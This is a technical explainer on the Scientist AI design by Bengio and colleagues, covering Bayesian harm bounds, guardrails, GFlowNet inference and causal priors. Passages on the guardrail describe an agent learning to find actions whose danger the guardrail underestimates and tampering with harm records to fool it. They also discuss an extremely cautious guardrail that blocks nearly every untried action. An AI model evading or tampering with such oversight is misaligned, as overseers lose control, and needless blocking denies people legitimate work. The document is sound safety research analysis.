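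Bengio and colleagues expect this prior to favour models that include facts about the world as well as claims. A single fact, such as the compound's toxicity, can explain laboratory results, patients' reports and the claims of many independent authors. A model without the fact would have to explain each separately, which takes more bits.

The training objective J has to satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ

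where Pₙ is the exact posterior after n records. Bengio and colleagues state this requirement without giving a formula for J. The log loss that trains prior-data fitted networks is not enough here, because it relies on a simulator that draws a new hypothesis for every data set. The real world supplies one data set, from one unknown hypothesis. The objective therefore has to enforce Bayes' rule in some other way, for instance by penalising probabilities that are inconsistent with one another, as the detailed balance equation does for causal graphs. Bengio and colleagues cite DAG-GFlowNet as an early implementation, but its largest simulated problems had 50 variables, whereas the Predictor is supposed to handle any statement in ordinary language.

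### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues define accuracy mainly as closeness to the posterior. They are most concerned about questions on which the Predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is not. For example, the Predictor might give a statement a probability above 0.99 when the posterior is below 0.98, or a probability below 0.01 when the posterior is above 0.02. Their argument that such cases become vanishingly rare has three steps:

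1. Assume that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior as training continues. For any margin, however small, the share of questions on which the two differ by more than that margin falls to zero.
2. In every case of the kind described, they differ by more than 0.01.
3. The share of such cases therefore falls to zero as well.

The logic is sound, but most of the dispute is about the assumption in step 1. Exact inference is infeasible, and DAG-GFlowNet's edge probabilities for the 11 proteins were still far from the exact ones. Bengio and colleagues answer that their claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, and that users can allow for error until then. For example, if the Predictor is within 0.03 of the posterior, an answer of 0.05 means that the posterior is at most 0.08. But for most statements in ordinary language, nobody can compute the exact posterior, so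 nobody can check that the error is within 0.03.

The result also concerns the share of questions asked, so a rare question could still get a confidently wrong answer, as they acknowledge. Questions about unprecedented dangers are likely to be rare.

The argument rests on several further assumptions:

- At least one of the candidate causal models is correct.
- The data eventually reveal everything that observation can reveal about which model is correct.
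- The mechanisms at work in the future are the same as those in the past.
- The network interprets statements as people do.

The last assumption could fail if, for example, the network treated "the compound is toxic" as meaning "most experts would call the compound toxic". Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage this, because a wrong meaning would fit poorly with measurements, paraphrases and contradictions elsewhere in the data. They call this a premise to be tested and suggest comparing answers to pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about someone's claim.

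The paper acknowledges that the posterior can be wrong if the data are insufficient, the prior is poor or no candidate hypothesis is correct. It also explicitly leaves open how much error limited computation causes, and whether a finite data set contains enough information to recognise a given hazard. Its main theorem concerns the risk that the Predictor develops hidden goals, and excludes harm from honest mistakes due to too little data or computation. Many confidently wrong predictions would be mistakes of this kind.

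LawZero's 2026 publications on the design propose experiments but report no results. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper in July, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and mentions experiments to test them. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as one researchers were still building. The available measurements come from earlier and smaller systems.

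### Sampling explanations with a language model

The closest precedent in ordinary language comes from Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They treat an explanation as a missing piece of text Z between a beginning X and an end Y. If X is "The cat was hungry" and Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", a good Z is "She ate a mouse". By Bayes' rule,

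P(Z | X, Y) ∝ P(X, Z, Y)

A language model can easily score the complete text on the right. Sampling Z is hard because the model writes from left to right and would have to choose Z to fit an ending it has not reached. Hu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a copy of the model with a GFlowNet objective, so that it would generate each Z with probability roughly proportional to its score.

A simple test compares GFlowNet training with ordinary reinforcement learning. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, produced some numbers much more often than others. Training with PPO, a standard method that maximises reward, taught it to produce valid numbers but did not remove this bias, because every valid number received the same reward. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one fell from 3.37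 to about 0.0001.

Hu and colleagues then tested GPT-J on two reasoning tasks. The first was to classify sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. The fine-tuned model wrote ten reasons for each sentence, gave an answer after each, and took the majority answer, which is a rough form of averaging over explanations. The second task was to solve addition and subtraction problems with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time.

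| Accuracy on new examples | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 64.3% | not listed | 71.4% |
| Reviews, 20 labelled examples | 69.1% | not listed | 81.1% |
| Reviews, 50 labelled examples | 89.7% | not listed | 87.7% |
| Arithmetic with 3 numbers | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| Arithmetic with 4 numbers | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| Arithmetic with 5 numbers | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

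The training problems had only three or four numbers, so the last row shows performance under a mild distribution shift. In that test, GFlowNet training was more than three times as accurate as supervised fine-tuning, but it still got most answers wrong. On the reviews, its advantage disappeared with 50 labelled examples, much as Bayesian adapters lost their advantage with larger training sets.

The method also worked with longer text. Hu and colleagues removed the fourth sentence from 100 five-sentence stories and had a smaller model, GPT-2 Large, fill the gap. On a standard measure of similarity to the original sentence, the model's sentences scored 0.184 with GFlowNet training and 0.094 with supervised fine-tuning.

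These results show that a network can learn to generate varied and useful explanations in text. The main tests measured accuracy and similarity rather than calibration, so they don't show that the network's probabilities are right. The scores come from the language model itself, so anything false the model has learned will distort them, however well the sampler works. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it does not address hallucination or miscalibration. Finding good explanations in the first place also remains an open problem. For the arithmetic task, Hu and colleagues started the store of training examples with 50 worked solutions.

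### Averaging or the worst plausible theory

Even an exact posterior does not determine how cautious to be. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

The 30% is an average over explanations, and an average can be low even when one plausible explanation predicts disaster. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study relying instead on the most harmful theory that is still plausible. Suppose several theories fit the data and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can underestimate the harm if the right theory is outweighed by others that predict less. Relying on whichever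 theory predicts the most harm never underestimates it, but a single implausible theory could then block every action, so plausibility has to be taken into account as well.

Suppose four theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 |

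Averaging adds up the products and gives 0.074. Bengio and colleagues propose two more cautious rules:

- The *product rule* picks the theory with the largest product and uses its probability of harm. Here that is theory 4, so the estimate is 0.95.
- The *plausible-set rule* goes down the list from the most probable theory. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

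With α = 0.1, the plausible-set rule keeps only theories 1 and 2, and the estimate is 0.02. With α = 0.05, it also keeps theory 3, which raises the estimate to 0.40. With α = 0.03, it keeps all four, and the estimate is 0.95. If the limit for acceptable risk is 10%, averaging allows the action, which will lead to harm 95% of the time if theory 4 is true.

All of these rules require harm to be a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to collect data about harm. If harm is defined in ordinary language, they suggest treating the definition's possible readings as part of the uncertainty, so that a cautious rule would follow the most cautious plausible reading.

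### A bound for independent data

The bound for the product rule starts from a result about the posterior. Assume that

- the observations are independent draws from the true theory;
- the candidate theories are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on;
- no two of them predict the same distribution of observations;
- the true theory has a prior probability above zero.

Then, with probability one, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as the data accumulate. Bengio and colleagues derive this from a 1949 theorem by J. L. Doob. It happens because each new observation, on average, raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory over any rival. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and a rival theory says 50%, the average gain is 0.28 bits per flip. Over 100 flips, that multiplies the odds by about 200 million.

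The harm bound follows quickly. Write h(τ) for the probability of harm under theory τ, τ* for the true theory and τ′ for the theory that the product rule picks. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

P(τ* | D) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′ | D) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*)

The left inequality holds because no theory has a higher posterior than τ*, and the right one because no theory has a larger product than τ′. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*). From then on, the product rule never underestimates the true probability of harm.

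Nobody can tell from the data when that point has come, and the rule can fail before then. Suppose theory 4 in the table is true but has a posterior of only 0.02. Its product is then 0.019, so the rule picks theory 3 and estimates the probability of harm at 0.40 instead of 0.95. With enough further data, averaging also works, because the true theory then has almost all the weight.

The condition that no two theories predict the same observations also excludes some of the most important cases. It can fail for causal graphs in the same Markov equivalence class and for two theories that differ only in what they predict for an action nobody has tried.

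If the true theory has zero prior probability, the posterior may never converge. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin and two candidate theories that err in opposite directions. Suppose one theory gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 theory by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 flips, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more. When that happens, Bayes' rule favours one of the two false theories by at least a million to one. As the flips continue, the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

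### A bound for dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are not independent. Bengio and colleagues prove another bound that holds even in this case, and even when different theories predict the same observations. The posterior of the true theory need not approach 1 in this setting, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the chance that the posterior ever drops below 0.005 is at most 5%.

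The proof looks at the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, which does not rise on average. Take the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and give the true theory and the 50% theory equal priors. The reciprocal starts at 2. After a head, the true theory's posterior is 0.615 and the reciprocal is 1.625. After a tail, they are 0.286 and 3.5. The average is

0.8 × 1.625 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 2

By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The reciprocal of the posterior grows 20-fold only if the posterior falls to a twentieth of its prior value.

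If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the plausible set contains the true theory at all times. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true probability. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for the product rule, but its bound is the largest product divided by δ times the prior. With the products in the table, a prior of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.038 / 0.005 = 7.6, which is no use as a bound because a probability can never exceed 1.

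When two theories predict the same observations but disagree about harm, the data never change the ratio of their probabilities. A small enough α keeps both in the set, and the rule keeps using the one that predicts more harm until a new kind of evidence separates them. Bengio and colleagues apply this to how a system records harm. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the rule could block the first attempt to tamper. After a successful attempt, the false records would favour the second theory, which is wrong.

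In practice, the system would have to approximate the plausible set, which Bengio and colleagues consider much harder than approximating the posterior. A missing mode can also distort an estimate from the plausible set more than it distorts an average. If a generator never produces theory 4, the average falls from 0.074 to 0.038, while the estimate from the plausible set with α = 0.03 falls from 0.95 to 0.40. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to search for theories that are both plausible and harmful, but they warn that an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

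### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a "bandit", a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten features, each on or off. A hidden list of the same kind determines which features are valuable. An arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has, and each reward is that average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and the agent at first considers them all equally probable.

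If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is the expected average reward of the best arm, so an arm whose average reward equals the threshold explodes half the time. The agent tends to choose arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. Before each of up to 25 choices, a guardrail blocks every arm whose estimated probability of explosion is above a limit. If it blocks all ten arms, the episode ends.

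The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail:

| Source of the estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|
| True theory, which the agent does not know | Almost no explosions at low limits, but many at a limit of 10% |
| Average over theories | No explosions at low limits, but frequent ones at higher limits, and usually less reward than with the true theory |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Blocks almost every arm, so there are few explosions and little reward |
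| Plausible set, intermediate α | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both explosions and reward |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Rarely blocks an arm, so explosions are frequent |
| Product rule | About as cautious as the plausible set with a small α |

Even with the true theory, a 10% limit on the risk of each choice doesn't prevent explosions, because small risks add up. If each of 25 choices has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

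In another 10,000 episodes, the agent chose arms at random and no guardrail intervened. The researchers compared the estimates from the plausible set with the true probabilities. For larger values of α, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. However, each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001, and a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005. When α was large, the good overall rate came from less dangerous arms, and the estimate was usually too low for arms that exploded half the time.

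The experiment gives little reason to prefer the plausible set to averaging, but its design favours averaging because the hidden list comes from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior. The averaged probabilities are therefore calibrated over many episodes, provided the agent computes them correctly, which is easy with 1,024 theories. A fairer comparison would include a wrong prior or a posterior that misses some theories.

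### The price of including the true theory

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, criticises the bound for depending on the true theory being among the candidates. The forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, but anyone can check its argument against the paper. According to the post, if the true theory is missing, the bound gives no guarantee, not even an approximate one. The post also argues that the case for the bound is circular, because confirming that the candidates include an adequate theory of the world would amount to solving the safety problem that the bound was meant to solve.

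The objection about a missing theory is correct about harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that even when the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to it in KL divergence, but those candidates can predict the observations well and still be badly wrong about the harm from a new action.

The charge of circularity goes too far, because a set of theories can include the true one without anyone knowing which it is. The 2026 paper, though not written as a reply to the post, does this by allowing programs of any length, on the grounds that every known scientific model can be expressed as a program. The proofs also require a countable set of theories, which programs provide but continuous network weights do not. Bengio and colleagues describe convergence to the truth as a delicate problem for uncountable sets.

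However, including every program makes the guarantee extremely cautious. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down, its prior is about 10^(−301), and a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 5 × 10^(−303). Suppose another theory agrees with the true one except that it predicts disaster from one untried action. If describing this exception takes another 50 bits, the variant is about 10^15 times less probable than the true theory. Once the data strongly favour the true theory, the variant has a posterior of about 10^(−15), which is still far above α. It stays in the plausible set, and the rule blocks the action, until someone tries it. The same is true of almost any other untried action.

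Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, but this would rule out such exceptions only for the actions demonstrated. A larger α would make the system more useful, but the guarantee would no longer hold, and someone would have to decide which theories are too far-fetched to count. They also propose looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that no theory would have to describe the whole world.

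The guardrail in the 2026 design uses the Predictor's averaged probabilities and a limit strict enough to allow for errors in them. It compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. If withholding carried almost no risk and the limit corresponded to a 10% chance of harm, an answer assessed with the four theories in the table would pass, even if theory 4 were true.

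## Whether a weight setting is itself a hypothesis

Bengio and colleagues present a network that generates hypotheses as an alternative to a distribution over networks. But the two approaches may differ only in degree, because a setting of the weights is also an explanation of the data, though not one people can read.

### From weights to functions

Once its weights are fixed, a network is a function from inputs to predicted probabilities, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) defines its prior over networks in this way. The prior probability of a function f is the total for all the weight settings that compute it:

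P(f) = Σ P(w), with the sum running over every w for which the network computes f

For continuous weights, the sum becomes an integral. All the settings that compute f have the same likelihood, so averaging exactly over weights gives the same predictions as averaging over functions. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (2023) treats the two as equivalent ways to state the problem.

The network that generates hypotheses may itself have the wrong weights. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation reduces it without more real data. They suggest estimating it with existing methods for measuring a predictor's errors. A distribution over the generator's weights would be one candidate.

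They even allow a hypothesis to contain the weights of a specialised predictor, as a last resort when no compact theory is available. The prior 2^(−L) gives such long hypotheses very low probability. At 16 bits per weight, a network with 272,000 weights takes about 4.35 million bits to write down. To be as probable as a 1,000-bit theory after seeing the data, it would need a log-likelihood about 4.35 million bits higher. The usual Gaussian prior over weights has no such penalty for using a network.

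### Two variables and an intervention

A small example can separate the effect of the prior from the effect of using weights. Let X = 1 if a person exercises regularly and Y = 1 if the person sleeps well, and suppose that

P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8, P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2

Overall, half of the people sleep well. How likely would a randomly chosen person be to sleep well if made to exercise? Assume for now that one variable causes the other and that they have no common cause.

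If exercise causes good sleep, the answer is 0.8. If good sleep causes exercise, making someone exercise does not affect their sleep, so the answer is 0.5, the ordinary rate. *Bayesian Causal Inference with Gaussian Process Networks* (2024) applies the same rule to larger graphs: if no path of arrows leads from the changed variable to the outcome, the prediction is the outcome's ordinary average. When both directions have a posterior probability of one half,

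P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Equal probabilities are reasonable here. Exercising without sleeping well and sleeping well without exercising each have a probability of 0.1, so swapping X and Y leaves the data unchanged. If the prior also treats the two variables alike, there is no reason to favour either direction.

An ordinary network that predicts Y from X, with an exact posterior over its weights, estimates the probability of good sleep among those who exercise at about 0.80 ± 0.02 with data from 1,000 people, and about 0.800 ± 0.002 with data from 100,000. These estimates are correct for people who exercise by choice but overconfident for people who are made to exercise, because the true value for them may be 0.5. If the two conditional probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the network would predict good sleep with 99% confidence, and the true probability under the intervention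 could still be 0.5.

A larger network would not help. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee, Bengio and colleagues (2021) studied models with one small network per variable, which takes the variable's direct causes and some random noise as input. They proved that such a model can reproduce any causal system, including its response to interventions. They also proved that matching a system's observations almost never guarantees matching its response to interventions, because other models fit the observations equally well but respond differently. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) draws the same conclusion about learned representations. Xia and colleagues address the problem by building assumptions about the causal graph into the network.

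Such assumptions can also be uncertain, and a distribution over weights can represent that uncertainty. Suppose a model has one set of weights for each causal direction, plus an extra weight s. If s is positive, the model generates X first and then Y from X. If s is negative, it generates Y first and then X from Y. Replacing the part that generates X with the constant 1 simulates an intervention. A Gaussian prior centred on zero makes the two signs of s equally probable. The observations do not change this, so s keeps its prior spread, like the weights on pixels that are always black. Averaging over the weights then gives 0.65.

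A generator of causal graphs, however, can be as overconfident as the ordinary network if its prior leaves out one causal direction. The 0.65 figure also depends on excluding a hidden common cause, such as a flexible job that makes both exercise and sleep easier. If such a job were the reason exercise and sleep are correlated, making someone exercise would also leave the probability of good sleep at 0.5.

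| Model, with exact inference | Answer for do(X=1) |
|---|---|
| Weight posterior for a network that predicts Y from X | 0.80 |
| Weight posterior that covers both directions | 0.65 |
| Graph posterior that covers both directions | 0.65 |
| Graph posterior that allows only X → Y | 0.80 |
| Graph posterior with both directions and a hidden common cause, all equally probable | 0.60 |

The gap between 0.80 and 0.65 therefore comes from the prior and from the question the model was built to answer, not from whether the candidates are weights or graphs. A weight setting is a hypothesis, but only about what its network represents, so a weight setting for a network that only maps X to Y is not a hypothesis about interventions.

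### Priors that favour one direction

Observations can sometimes favor one causal direction over the other, even when the best-fitting model in each direction fits equally well. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023) assume that the distribution of a cause carries no information about how it produces its effect. A prior that satisfies this assumption in one direction often violates it in the other. When that happens, some data sets are more probable under one direction than under the other.

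Suppose good sleep is rarer, with a probability of 0.18 among people who exercise and 0.02 among the rest, so that P(Y=1) = 0.1. Give every unknown probability in each model an independent, uniform prior between 0 and 1. As data accumulate, the odds of X → Y against Y → X approach

P(Y=1) × P(Y=0) / [P(X=1) × P(X=0)] = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36

The posterior probability of X → Y therefore settles at about 26%. If exercise causes sleep, good sleep can be this rare only if both conditional probabilities are low, which is a coincidence under uniform priors, whereas no such coincidence is needed if sleep is the cause.

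But a small change to the prior removes this preference. If the prior for the cause's probability p is 6p(1 − p), which mildly favours values near 1/2, the two directions are equally probable whatever the data. The predicted effect of making someone exercise is then 0.14 instead of 0.12. Both priors look reasonable and satisfy the assumption about causes and effects.

The language used to write hypotheses can matter in the same way. Suppose that, in the original example, Y → X takes one bit more to write down than X → Y. Under the prior 2^(−L), X → Y is then twice as probable, and the answer rises from 0.65 to 0.70. With ten extra bits it would be 0.7997. Ten bits of evidence for Y → X would cancel this advantage, but when the data cannot distinguish the two directions, the choice of language affects the answer permanently. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether Bayesian methods are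 neutral enough about the choice of theories.

In a distribution over weights, the network's design plays the role that the language plays in a distribution over hypotheses. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments using near-exact sampling on networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Changing only the activation function hardly affected accuracy, but away from the training data the predictions ranged from smooth and overconfident to unstable.

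Limited computation can also create an unintended preference for theories whose consequences are easier to compute. Bengio and colleagues expect an approximate system to underestimate how well a theory fits when its consequences are hard to compute. For large molecules, it might therefore favour approximate rules from chemistry over the equations of quantum physics. They see this as useful, because the approximations give workable predictions. The theories a system favours would then also depend partly on how much computation is available.

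### When the true hypothesis is missing

Dhir, Power and van der Wilk tested their method on pairs of variables with a known causal direction. On data simulated from their own model, the method's estimated error rate was about zero. On a standard collection of real pairs, it scored 78.3, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. This was the best score of the ten methods compared, but much worse than the simulation suggested.

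They also bound the difference between the estimated and the true error rate:

|true error − estimated error| ≤ ½ (d₁ + d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ measure how far the model's distribution of data sets is from the real one under each direction. Each is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If both are 0.2, the true error could be 20% even when the estimated error is zero. In practice nobody knows the real distributions, so the bound is more useful for explaining the failure than for predicting one.

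A method can do worse than guessing when its assumptions are badly wrong. One older method assumes linear effects with non-Gaussian noise. It scored 3.3 on a set of simulated pairs that mostly violated this assumption, which means it almost always ranked the wrong direction higher.

Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2016), in *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding Of Two Discrete Variables*, allow for hidden common causes. Their classifier uses only the joint distribution of the two variables, and they accept that some error is unavoidable. Their approach is more cautious than ruling out common causes in advance, but it still relies on a prior in which the cause's distribution and the mechanism are independent.

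Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, measured how much a wrong prior worsens the predictions of a network that averages over causal graphs. Their network, MACE-TNP, has one weight setting and, much like Do-PFN, learns from simulated data sets and interventions. In a two-variable case where observations cannot reveal the direction of causation, its predictions converged to the correct average over both directions, which still differed from the true effect. Adding five observations from an intervention brought the predictions closer to the true effect.

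They then tried three variables, with effects that were either smooth random curves from Gaussian processes or random neural networks. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

| | Gaussian-process effects | Neural-network effects |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-TNP trained on the same kind of effect | 563.9 | 527.9 |
| MACE-TNP trained on the other kind | 678.0 | 608.3 |
| MACE-TNP trained on both kinds | 583.9 | 531.0 |
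| Best competing method that averages over graphs | 628.5 | 588.0 |
| Method that picks a single graph | 749.4 | 815.6 |

With the wrong simulator, MACE-TNP did worse than the best competing method in both tests, although it still beat the method that picks a single graph. Adding the missing kind of effect to the simulator recovered most of the lost performance, but the researchers knew what was missing. When a common cause was hidden, the network's error levelled off above zero however many observations it received.

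### Does the prior do the work?

Critics of Bengio's proposals object that averaging over networks does not remove a false pattern that most of those networks have learned. They also ask why, if a better prior would help, we should not add it to ordinary training as a penalty.

Suppose every training photograph with a cow shows grass, and no other photograph does. Networks that detect grass and networks that detect the animal's shape fit the training data equally well. If the prior gives the grass detectors 99% of the probability, so does the posterior. For a photograph of a cow on a beach, the exact average then gives a 99% probability that there is no cow. If the prior divides the probability equally between the two kinds of network, the average gives 50%. The objection that averaging alone guarantees little is therefore correct.

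The suggestion about penalties is only partly right, because ordinary training with a penalty of −log P(w) finds a single setting of the weights. This is enough if the better prior clearly favours the correct explanation, but a single setting cannot represent a tie. In the sleep example, if the penalty treats both signs of s alike, training ends at one sign or the other, so the network outputs 0.8 or 0.5, never 0.65. An ordinary network can still learn to output 0.65 if it trains on simulated interventions from both directions, as MACE-TNP does, but this changes the training data and the task, and the averaging happens during training.

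Defenders reply that the Bayesian approach could also represent improbable hypotheses more efficiently than an ensemble. If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 2%, ten independent samples from the posterior will miss it 82% of the time, and it takes 149 samples to have a 95% chance of including it. They add that it might be easier to prove things about a Bayesian system, and that people might be able to read and revise its prior. Critics answer that readable models would be valuable in an ordinary ensemble too. The defenders concede that the practical benefits are speculative until someone proposes a concrete algorithm.

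In *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) tested how much the prior matters for distributions over weights. Their method learns a Gaussian prior over the weights from many related data sets and trains other networks to approximate the posterior for each set. Functions drawn from the learned priors were almost indistinguishable from the sawtooth curves, step functions and simulated heart signals in the training data. Priors over weights can therefore express detailed knowledge, even though nobody would know how to write such priors by hand.

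They compared six inference methods on three artificial problems and on rainfall in central Europe, where they withheld all measurements from Switzerland at test time. Replacing the standard prior with the learned one almost always improved the predictions. But the methods still differed considerably under the learned prior, so the quality of inference also mattered.

Learning a prior requires several related data sets, and it can overfit when there are few. In a test on predicting the age of shellfish with only two training data sets, learning 80% of the prior and fixing the rest worked better than learning all of it. Rochussen and Fortuin conclude that researchers should put more effort into learning good priors and less into extracting posteriors from dubious ones.

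### Priors on functions and on data

Many researchers take a middle position, in which the candidates are still neural networks but the prior describes their behaviour. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives the motivation, which is that knowledge about a subject is hard to translate into a prior over weights. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) calls the alternative a function-space prior and names Gaussian processes as a natural choice. In a common version, the correlation between the function's values at two inputs a distance r apart is

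exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where the user chooses the length ℓ. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. After one exact observation, the standard deviation of the prediction is 80% of its prior value at a distance of 1 and more than 99.9% at a distance of 3. The user can thus directly require uncertainty to grow away from the data.

One way to give a network a function-space prior is to compare functions, rather than weights, at a chosen set of inputs during variational inference. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) instead adjusts both the weight prior and each unit's activation function until a wide, shallow network behaves like a chosen Gaussian process. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* points out, however, that researchers usually leave the function-space prior implicit in the network's architecture and weight prior.

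Rochussen and Fortuin object that a Gaussian-process prior makes the network imitate a simpler model and lose its ability to learn layered features. Such a prior also does not solve the causal problem. A function-space prior for predicting Y from X still leads to 0.8 in the sleep example, because the function does not describe the effects of interventions.

Another option is a prior on the data. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, proposes the following procedure:

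1. Draw some imagined data points from a distribution that expresses prior knowledge.
2. Give the real and imagined points random weights in the training loss.
3. Train a network on this mixture.
4. Repeat with new imagined points and new random weights. The spread of the networks' predictions is the epistemic uncertainty.

A number α sets the strength of the prior. With α = 10 and 90 real observations, the imagined points have on average about a tenth of the total weight. These points can lie where there are no real data, so the networks continue to disagree there. In tests where an agent must explore to find rewards, Vashishtha's method matched or outperformed ensembles while storing only one network at a time. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) also argues for priors on data, on the grounds that changes to individual weights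 do not correspond to meaningful changes in what a network computes.

### Computation and readability

With the same candidates and the same prior, exact inference gives the same answer in either family, but approximate inference may not. In the model with the extra weight s, the likelihood depends on only one set of weights at a time. While s is positive, the data don't constrain the weights for Y → X, so those weights will usually fit the data badly when s changes sign. A sampling chain can therefore stay on one side for a very long time and return 0.8 or 0.5. Five separately trained networks, each equally likely to end on either side, would all end on the same side about 6% of the time. A program that scores the two graphs directly avoids this problem, but its advantage shrinks once there are too many graphs to list.

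Bengio and colleagues also expect explicit hypotheses to require less real data. They compare the rules of Go, which fit on a page, with the large network needed to play it well. A system that has the rules can simulate as many games as it needs for practice. Likewise, it can use a causal hypothesis to simulate interventions that nobody has carried out, though the simulations are only as accurate as the hypothesis.

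Readable hypotheses help most when one is missing. Someone reading a list of causal graphs can notice that Y → X is missing and add it, whereas finding the same gap in an ordinary network requires working out what its weights represent. Even in a Scientist AI, only the hypotheses would be readable. Bengio and colleagues expect that the network that turns hypotheses into answers will often remain opaque, much as a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water cannot fully explain an intuitive guess about where the water will go.

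## Scores for uncertainty and what they miss

If the two families share the same candidates and prior, only tests of approximate methods can show that one has a practical advantage, and the result depends on which score the test uses. All the usual scores can fail to reveal confidently wrong predictions.

### Log loss, calibration and selective error

The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 6.6 bits for p = 0.01. Researchers average it over all test questions, and overconfidence raises the average. If an event happens 70% of the time, a model that assigns it a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that assigns it 0.9 has an average loss of 1.10 bits.

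Calibration error compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies. One sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability and calculates

calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in bin b) × |frequency of the event in b − mean stated probability in b|

Suppose a model gives 100 events a probability of 0.9, and 80 of them happen. It gives another 100 events a probability of 0.2, and 20 of them happen. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

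A perfectly calibrated model can be almost uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has a calibration error of zero. A second forecaster who correctly gives a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest also has a calibration error of zero. Log loss distinguishes the two, at 0.88 bits for the first forecaster and 0.47 bits for the second.

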